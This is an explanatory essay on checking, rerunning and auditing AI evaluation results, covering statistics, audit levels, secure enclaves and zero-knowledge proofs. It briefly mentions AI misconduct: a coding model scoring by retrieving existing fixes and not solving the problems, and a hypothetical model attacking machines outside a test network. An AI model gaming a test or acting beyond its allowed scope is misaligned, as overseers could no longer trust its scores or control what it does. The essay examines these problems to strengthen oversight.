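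New evidence can also change a judgment even when no scores change. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made this change in a new document and left its earlier assessments as they were. A dated note in the older cards pointing to the new rating would still help readers.

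### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Before a drug trial begins, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, which are the things they will measure. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes afterwards without telling readers. For example, if a drug fails to reduce deaths, the researchers might leave deaths out and report that patients spent fewer days in hospital.

COMPare, a project led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, measured how often this happens. Its team checked the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the trials' registered plans. On average, a report correctly covered 76% of the primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of the secondary ones. It also added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team found that 58 trials needed a correction and wrote to the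 journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

Registration evidently didn't prevent switching, even in journals that had endorsed rules against it. It did make the switching detectable, because the team could compare the reports with the registered plans. But someone had to make that comparison, and an editor had to agree to publish the result.

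AI developers are in a weaker position on both counts. A medical journal is at least separate from the drug company, but an AI developer runs the test, writes the card and controls the page where a correction would appear. An outsider who finds a switched result has to publish the finding elsewhere, as Forlini did.

A registered plan also has to state the metric, the number of attempts, the rule for exclusions and the threshold. If the developer of the hacking test had registered only "performance on cyber tasks", it could report the success rate, the average partial credit or the best of several attempts and still follow the plan. Even a specific plan can't make a poor test informative, because a developer could register 200 tasks too hard for any current model and truthfully report a low score.

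COMPare accepted changes that the researchers had declared in their report. This rule suits AI tests too, because a developer that discovers a broken scorer halfway through should fix it, and the purpose of the plan is to make sure the fix appears as a change.

### Does freezing results preserve known errors?

The main objection to fixed results is that wrong numbers stay in circulation. For example, the Sonnet 4.6 card still links to the February 10 version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. That version predates the BrowseComp correction, and its changelog doesn't mention the error because Anthropic found it later.

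Keeping the old version online is better than deleting it, which would fix this problem but also break the link and remove the evidence of what Anthropic first published. The usual web address should lead to the newest version, and the old file's address should open a page with a prominent warning and a link to the correction. The warning should go on that page rather than in the file, because editing the file would change its hash. Medical journals similarly keep retracted papers online, normally with a clear label.

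If a card accidentally includes working attack instructions or someone's personal data, leaving that material up would be irresponsible, even to keep the record complete. The developer can remove the passage, state in its place what kind of material it removed and when, and keep the full original under restricted access.

Open corrections can make an honest company look careless. Anthropic's changelogs give journalists a ready list of its mistakes, while a company that silently edits its pages appears to have made none. As long as corrections are voluntary, some companies will therefore probably publish them and others won't, and a shared format for notices would help only if most large developers used it. Until then, independent archives help somewhat by making silent edits riskier. For example, the changes to OpenAI's launch post probably drew more attention than a four-line note explaining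 them would have.

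## Running the evaluation again

When a fault can't be corrected from stored transcripts, or the developer no longer has them, the remaining option is to run the model on the tasks again. A rerun produces new evidence about the model, but it can't show what happened in the original run. This matters most for rare events. Suppose the model attacks a machine outside the test network once in 200 attempts on average, and a lost transcript recorded one such attack. A full rerun of the 200 hacking tasks would miss that behavior about 37% of the time, so a rerun with no attacks wouldn't show that the first report was wrong.

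### Three ways to repeat a test

| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | What a different score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Everything the developer can control | Chance, or a change that nobody noticed |
| Repeat with known changes | Everything except the listed changes | The effect of those changes, plus chance |
| New test of the same claim | The model and the ability in question | One set of tasks is harder or more faulty than the other, plus chance |

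An exact repeat shows how much the score varies by chance, but it also repeats every fault in the test, such as broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, are broken.

Rerunning an evaluation with a known change can show how much a fault affected the score. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the code's history, restricted internet access and ran the test again, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Re-scoring the first run to exclude every retrieved success would have left about 32%. The model could evidently solve many of those problems without retrieving the fix, which only a rerun could show.

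A new test uses newly written tasks. If the invented developer's model also solved about 30% of 200 new hacking tasks, the result would support the safety claim better than an exact repeat would, because it would no longer depend on the original tasks. If the model solved 45%, the developer would have to find out whether the new tasks were too easy or the old ones too hard.

### What must still exist

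| Component | How it disappears | What preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The provider retires the model or puts new weights behind the same name | An archived copy of the weights, and a right to run it |
| Inference software, which runs the model | An update changes the defaults or the arithmetic | A saved copy of the software, with its settings and the type of chip |
| Harness | Newer tools stop working with older models | The code's commit, its installed packages and the exported settings |
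| Environment | A container label points to a new image, or a web page moves | Images cited by digest, and saved copies of web pages |
| Grader | The provider retires the grader model | Archived weights, or a set of transcripts with trusted verdicts for testing a replacement |
| Tasks | Someone repairs, replaces or deletes them | Numbered versions, with the old files kept |

Developers often overlook the inference software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks and changed only this software. In half of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest scores were at most 3.2 points apart, but in the worst case they were 16.6 points apart. One model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 machine learning publications and concluded that researchers rarely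 report which inference software they used.

The environment can change even when the test's own code doesn't. Qin and Tong excluded four evaluations from their census for this reason. One was a set of hacking challenges that downloads its container images without digests. Another, OSWorld, fixes the version of its main code but downloads a package of fonts from a branch that its owners can update. The fonts matter because OSWorld tests how well models use a computer screen, and different fonts can change what is on the screen.

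Computing resources also affect the result. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six resource allocations and found a 6-point gap in scores between the largest and the smallest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Moderate extra capacity mostly prevented false failures, while larger allocations helped the agents solve more problems. Some environments are hard to run at all. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble.

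If the original grader is no longer available, the developer can use its replacement to grade both the old and the new transcripts, so that the two runs at least have the same grader. This is another reason to keep the old transcripts after a rerun seems to have made them obsolete.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the *inspect log export-config* command exports a run's settings from its Inspect log to a file. The file contains the task, the model, any models in other roles, the generation settings, the solver (the part of the harness that directs the attempt) and the evaluation settings. Passing this file to *inspect eval --run-config* starts a new run. The file identifies the model by name, so it helps only if that name still refers to the same weights. Inspect's *eval-retry* command only resumes an interrupted run, so its output is not an independent rerun.

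Before a full rerun, it makes sense to check that the model is working normally. NAAIMES warns that a provider or an evaluator may unintentionally serve a degraded version of it, for example because of a software bug or a wrongly formatted prompt. It recommends running a small exploratory set first and investigating any large difference from published scores.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

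A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

Rounding can make a model give a different answer when the same prompt is run again. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on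 that token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect. Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

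This consistency takes extra computing time. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where output fell by 56% because one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer and the whole batch had to use the slower routines. An evaluator with its own server can accept the delay, although it may need to extend the test's time limits. Customers of commercial models generally don't have that option. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee repeatable output, and quotes Anthropic's warning that identical inputs may give different results even at temperature zero.

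Sending one request at a time doesn't always solve the problem either. Many servers save their work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next message, a technique called prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs of 80 multi-step tool-use tasks with and without caching, always with a batch size of one. Repeated runs without caching matched in every token, but with caching a Qwen model took a different path from the uncached version in 37.4% of task attempts, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. Restoring the cache to the same state made the cached runs repeatable. The server's command for erasing the cache didn't help, because it reported success but left the contents in place.

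These differences don't necessarily make a model better or worse on average. The same researchers found that caching changed some answers to grade-school mathematics problems from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. The model answered each of those problems in a single reply, but in a long task a small difference can decide the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at one coding task at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. The two attempts searched different parts of the code, and only the second succeeded.

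Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this variation, but one model solved only 20.4% of the tasks at zero, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer that sets the temperature to zero only to make a test repeatable may therefore underestimate what its customers' version can do.

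### When a rerun gives 74 instead of 60

Suppose the invented developer reruns its 200 hacking tasks and the model solves 74 instead of 60. The score has risen by 7 points, from 30% to 37%, and has crossed the 35% threshold. If the two runs are treated as separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 200) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16 points. It includes zero, so the rerun does not refute the first result. It doesn't confirm it either, since the interval also includes a rise of 15 points. With 200 tasks per run, this kind of comparison reliably detects only changes of about 13 points or more. (Here "reliably" means four times out of five.)

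If both runs used the same tasks and the developer still has the individual verdicts, it can learn more by comparing them task by task. Suppose 8 tasks went from success to failure and 22 from failure to success. The formula for comparing two scorers also applies here and gives an interval of about 2 to 12 points, so the difference is probably not just chance. If instead 25 tasks went from success to failure and 39 from failure to success, the interval would be about −1 to 15 points, but the totals would still be 60 and 74, so a developer that kept only the totals couldn't tell the two cases apart.

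More reruns reduce the random error in the new result but not in the original one, so if the original evaluation was a single run, its error stays in the comparison however many times the developer repeats the test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for evaluations of 500 tasks with typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each system and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The best time to do several runs is therefore during the original evaluation, while the checkpoint and the software are still available.

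A developer that runs an evaluation several times can also choose which result to report. If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error of one run of 200 independent tasks is about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of five such runs is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so a developer that published only that run would report about 33.8% on average. On a test of dangerous abilities, a lower score looks safer, and the lowest of the five runs would average about 26.2%.

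The bias is smaller if all five runs use the same tasks and the model nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 2.4 points on 200 tasks. Picking the best of five runs would then add about 2.8 points to the score.

Choosing the best run is different from openly reporting how many tasks the model solves at least once in several attempts. One of the coding agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. For hacking, the 52.9% figure may be the most relevant, because an attacker can often try again.

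All these calculations depend on how independent the results are. Running 200 tasks five times gives 1,000 verdicts. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6, these carry about as much information about hacking tasks in general as 294 independent verdicts:

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) ≈ 294

Results on different tasks can be correlated too. If the 200 tasks came from 20 templates of ten tasks each, with a correlation of 0.3 within a template, they would give only as much information as about 54 independent tasks, and the standard error of a 30% score would be 6.2 points instead of 3.2. The server can also link otherwise unrelated attempts. A slow hour at the provider may make many attempts run out of time, and with some caching software the order of the tasks affects the output.

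### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR's January 2026 update of its time horizon estimates was a large repeat evaluation with known changes. METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed the definitions or human time estimates of 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. At the same time, it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect.

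METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the harness. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before their provider retired them.

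| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old 95% intervals, which were very wide. The November version of GPT-4 was an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes, just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. Estimates generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

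METR had changed the tasks and the software together, so to separate their effects it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both models had significantly higher task scores in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in Vivaria and Inspect. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the new tasks and chance.

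METR could make this comparison only because it still had a working copy of Vivaria and access to the models. A developer replacing its harness could do the same by running a few models through both versions before retiring the old one.

### Agreeing on a rerun in advance

Once a result is in dispute, the developer and the evaluator each have a reason to prefer rerun terms that favor them. They can avoid this by agreeing on the terms before the first run. The table lists terms that could work for the invented hacking test.

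| Question | A possible term |
|---|---|
| What triggers a rerun? | A fault that affected the attempts themselves, the loss of transcripts needed for the claim, or a score within two standard errors of the threshold |
| Who pays? | The developer pays for computing and for the evaluator's time, at a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Which checkpoint? | The one behind the original claim, and also the one on sale if they differ |
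| How many runs? | Five complete runs, with no early stopping |
| Which settings? | The exported settings, the same inference software and the same budget, with every unavoidable change listed |
| What gets published? | Every run, including crashed ones, along with the original result |
| Which figure counts? | The average of all valid runs, with the rule for validity fixed beforehand |

The trigger for a rerun must not depend on whether the developer likes the score. The invented result of 30% would qualify, and so would a result of 40%, because both are less than two standard errors (6.5 points) from the 35% threshold. Rerunning only unwelcome scores would bias the evaluation toward passing, because failing results would get another chance while passing results would never be rechecked.

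The same applies to partial reruns. If a missing file affected 30 tasks, the evaluator should rerun all 30, including any that the model solved. Rerunning only the failures can raise the score but not lower it. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each of the 140 failed tasks on a second attempt, rerunning only those tasks would add about 14 successes, or 7 points, without any change in the model's ability.

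Payment matters because reruns take staff time as well as computing. METR makes six attempts at each task, which takes about a day in theory. With setup, restarts and checks for reward hacking, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. An outside evaluator might not be able to afford that every time a developer disputed a result. The developer also has to keep the checkpoint usable, so the agreement needs an end date, such as three years after it stops selling the model.

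OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness, the safeguards, and the limits on turns, tokens, retries and time. A rerun agreement needs the same details. If one of the original components no longer exists, the parties should run the old and new versions side by side where they can, as METR did, and otherwise call the result a new test.

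The number of runs has to be fixed in advance because a developer could otherwise stop when the average suited it. After runs of 60 and 74 successes, the average is 33.5%, just below the threshold, but the 95% interval would be about 29% to 38% even if all 400 attempts were independent. A developer that stopped there could truthfully publish both runs and still have influenced the result by choosing when to stop. If five runs had been agreed in advance, it would have to do the other three.

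## How outsiders can check a result

A rerun agreement helps only the parties that signed it. A customer, journalist or regulator who doubts the invented developer's 30% has to work with what the developer has published or will share. Some checks need only a list of verdicts, while others need the model itself.

### Five checks, from the cheapest up

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can find | What it can't find |
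|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the totals | The verdict on every attempt, and the aggregation rule | Wrong arithmetic and unexplained exclusions | Wrong verdicts |
| Re-score a random sample | Some full transcripts | Common scoring mistakes | Rare scoring mistakes |
| Re-score everything | All the transcripts, and a scorer the outsider trusts | Every mistake that the new scorer recognises | How the model would have done with working tasks or a better harness |
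| Rerun the test | The same checkpoint, harness and tasks | Results that depended on luck, and perhaps invented transcripts | Faults built into the tasks or the harness |
| Design a new test | Access to the model | Tasks that were too hard, too narrow or already familiar to the model | Mistakes in the developer's own calculation |

Recomputing the totals takes minutes, while a new test can take months because someone has to write and validate the tasks. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, which are sometimes enough. If the developer's own list of verdicts contains 66 successes and that doesn't work out to the published 30%, outsiders can show that the published figure is wrong without running the model.

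Checks that take more work don't replace those that take less, because a new test can't reveal that the developer miscounted. None of the five checks can show that the developer disclosed all its runs. That requires a register made before the runs began.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose the scorer gave the wrong verdict on 2% of the transcripts in a large archive. A randomly chosen transcript then has a 98% chance of being correctly scored, and the chance that all of 149 random transcripts are correctly scored is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. An outsider who reads 149 therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. For an error rate e, the number to read is

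n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, an outsider needs to read 59 randomly chosen transcripts if the error rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. An outsider who reads 149 and finds no mistakes can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. If they find three, the best estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 5.8%, so a sample large enough to reveal mistakes may be too small to estimate their rate precisely.

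The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every mistake. A reader who notices only 80% of them would need 186 transcripts instead of 149.

Outsiders have to read a larger share of a small archive to find rare scoring errors. If 2% of the invented developer's 200 transcripts were wrongly scored, that would be four transcripts, and an outsider would have to read 105 of the 200 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the outsider may not need to detect an error rate that low. Ten wrongly scored failures would bring the model up to the 35% threshold, and reading 36 of the 140 failures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten. Outsiders can therefore read less if they first work out how many mistakes would overturn the safety claim.

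The developer should commit to the full set of transcripts, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree, before the outsider chooses which ones to read. This order matters as much as the size of the sample, because a developer that knows which transcripts will be read can clean up those and leave the rest.

The developer also must not be able to influence which records are sampled. If a program picks the sample using the published root as its source of randomness, the developer could change something trivial in the archive, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat this until the sample contained no mistakes. With a 5% chance of a clean sample each time, this would take about 20 attempts on average, which a computer can make very quickly. Picking the sample with a random number that an independent service publishes after the commitment prevents this.

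*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving what an AI provider ran, shows how many more checks can be needed when a provider can keep trying for a random sample that misses its errors. If half of a computation is wrong, five random checks will reveal it 97% of the time. To guard against a provider that can make 2⁶⁴ attempts at a favorable sample, the proposal uses 105 checks in each of three categories.

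### Four levels of audit

Outsiders who report that they "found no problems" may have spent a week sending prompts to the model or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could say | What it could miss | Cost |
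|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model and sees a few internal documents | "In three weeks, we found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule" | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
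| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | "The company has no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | "The company is complying, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat" | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

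For evaluation records, the largest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests but mostly trusts the company's statements, so it may never see the transcripts behind the system card. An AAL-2 auditor receives samples of the test logs and repeats some of the company's evaluations, so it can find cherry-picked results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers get.

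The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. For example, the main product might be well controlled while the company uses a riskier version with more permissions internally. The levels describe how deeply the auditor looked, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could still conclude that the safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice. Many assessments fell well short of it. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also faced problems such as strict request limits and models that changed during the test.

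Some evaluators now have more time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2. But that level also requires access to extensive internal documents and interviews across several departments, and OpenAI can refuse to provide some information. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

There are several objections to the scheme, and Brundage and colleagues concede some of them. Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for box-ticking. The public tends to think an audit guarantees more than it does, and a numbered level could encourage the same mistake. Small companies might abandon products because they can't afford even the lowest level.

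Giving auditors unrestricted access conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to share only the minimum information necessary. Several of the paper's many authors are also employed by METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if companies adopted the levels. That doesn't make the levels wrong, but the cost and feasibility estimates would be more convincing if they came from completed audits.

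### Running the test inside secure hardware

Giving the evaluator deeper access exposes the developer's weights, and letting the developer check the test more closely exposes the evaluator's questions. Running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, is one way to protect both. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator can't normally read or change.

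Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test procedure around this idea:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted program and questions.
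4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test.
5. The enclave publishes the score in a public log, with a second attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
6. Later, a customer can use the model through another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. The drop probably came from compressing the model to fit in the enclave, because the compressed version scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside it.

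The prototype was slow and expensive because Nitro has no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The enclave run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU run's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in their table that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Newer hardware has removed most of that penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with a well-configured system, and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. However, *Benchmarking Confidential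 GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users on a single older chip and advises operators to measure each model separately.

These measurements cover running a model, not a complete safety test. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute have tried a mutually private evaluation in H100 enclaves, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

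Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, including its signing keys and its defenses against attack. According to the survey, recent designs have kept overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This matters for safety tests because the developer may own the building where the computer stands. It would be better to put the computer in a data center that belongs to neither party.

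An attestation also shows only that a particular program produced the score, not that the program scored the answers correctly. If the scorer rejects correct answers because they are in quotation marks, the enclave will still attest the wrong result. Such an error is hard to correct later in the Cambridge design because the program outputs only one overall score. To allow re-scoring, the program would also have to save the transcripts, perhaps in encrypted form for a neutral holder. In a hacking test, the network under attack would have to run inside an enclave too, or outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of what that network returned.

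### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. It is a file that shows that someone performed a computation correctly, without revealing the secret data used in it, which here is the model's weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to evaluations. (A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) Their method has five steps:

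1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic steps, and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the test in the normal way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, it makes a proof that a model with a particular weight hash produced that output from that input.
4. It publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof that reveals only the overall score.
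5. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from a model with the same hash.

South and colleagues demonstrated this only on small models, including image classifiers and a tiny language model, and a language model needed a separate proof for every token. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that ezkl, the toolkit South and colleagues used, took 237 seconds to make one proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters, while its own system took about 14 seconds on a laptop.

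By the end of 2026, researchers had made proofs for models more than a million times larger. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion in a single run by proving only a random sample of the model's layers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved complete replies from models with about 32 billion. Anthropic's team tested its November 2026 prototype, FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), on the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

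| System | Model size | Time to make a proof | Checking | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations only | Under half a second | The developer sees the questions |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | From 19 seconds on one processor core | Not zero-knowledge, so repeated proofs would leak secret weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | At most 1,024 tokens, and by default it checks one generated token |

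These systems still need a lot of computing time. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, and Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as its ordinary computation. But proof times have fallen quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

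For agent tests, FlashProve's limit on conversation length is a bigger obstacle than its speed. Suppose each of the 200 hacking transcripts has 100,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate of about 110 tokens a second, one GPU would need roughly 50 hours for all of them, which a developer could easily afford. But FlashProve can't handle conversations that long, and longer conversations would also require more computation per token.

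Another problem is that most of these proofs cover a slightly different model. Rounding can make ordinary AI software give different answers to the same prompt, so the proof systems use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the tokens the whole-number model ranked first, and none matched at every position. In Solberg's test, the two versions of one model ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time.

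A whole-number version of a model may lose little average ability. Solberg's versions of two Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics. But one different token can change the rest of a long hacking attempt, so a developer couldn't use these systems to prove the transcripts it already had. It would have to rerun the safety test on the whole-number version, then either sell that version or argue that the difference doesn't matter.

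Song tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The guarantee is weaker, because with the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale cheating, such as substituting a cheaper model.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model's weights but may reveal the test questions to the developer. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't train the model on them first. But once the developer has seen the questions, the auditor needs new ones for the next model. An enclave can keep both the weights and the questions secret, so it suits an evaluator that wants to use the same test for several years.

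Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model produced certain outputs. The outsider still has to judge the tasks, the scorer and what the tools returned. FlashProve's security proofs cover the protocol and a slow reference program, but the faster checking program has no formal guarantee. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

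Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers have a commercial reason to show evaluators one version of a model and sell another. Outside evaluators could use FlashProve to detect such a switch, which is one of the uses Anthropic suggests. This may be its most practical use for now, though it is narrower than proving a safety score. It would need only short test replies, but the provider would have to serve a version of the model that the proof system supports. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own services.

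### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A check can confirm a number and still change what readers should conclude from it. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The introduction to the Japanese version gives the score without naming the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had measured 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

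ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for this purpose.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
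|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the 37-point gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. Changing only the harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score, and the runs were cheaper.

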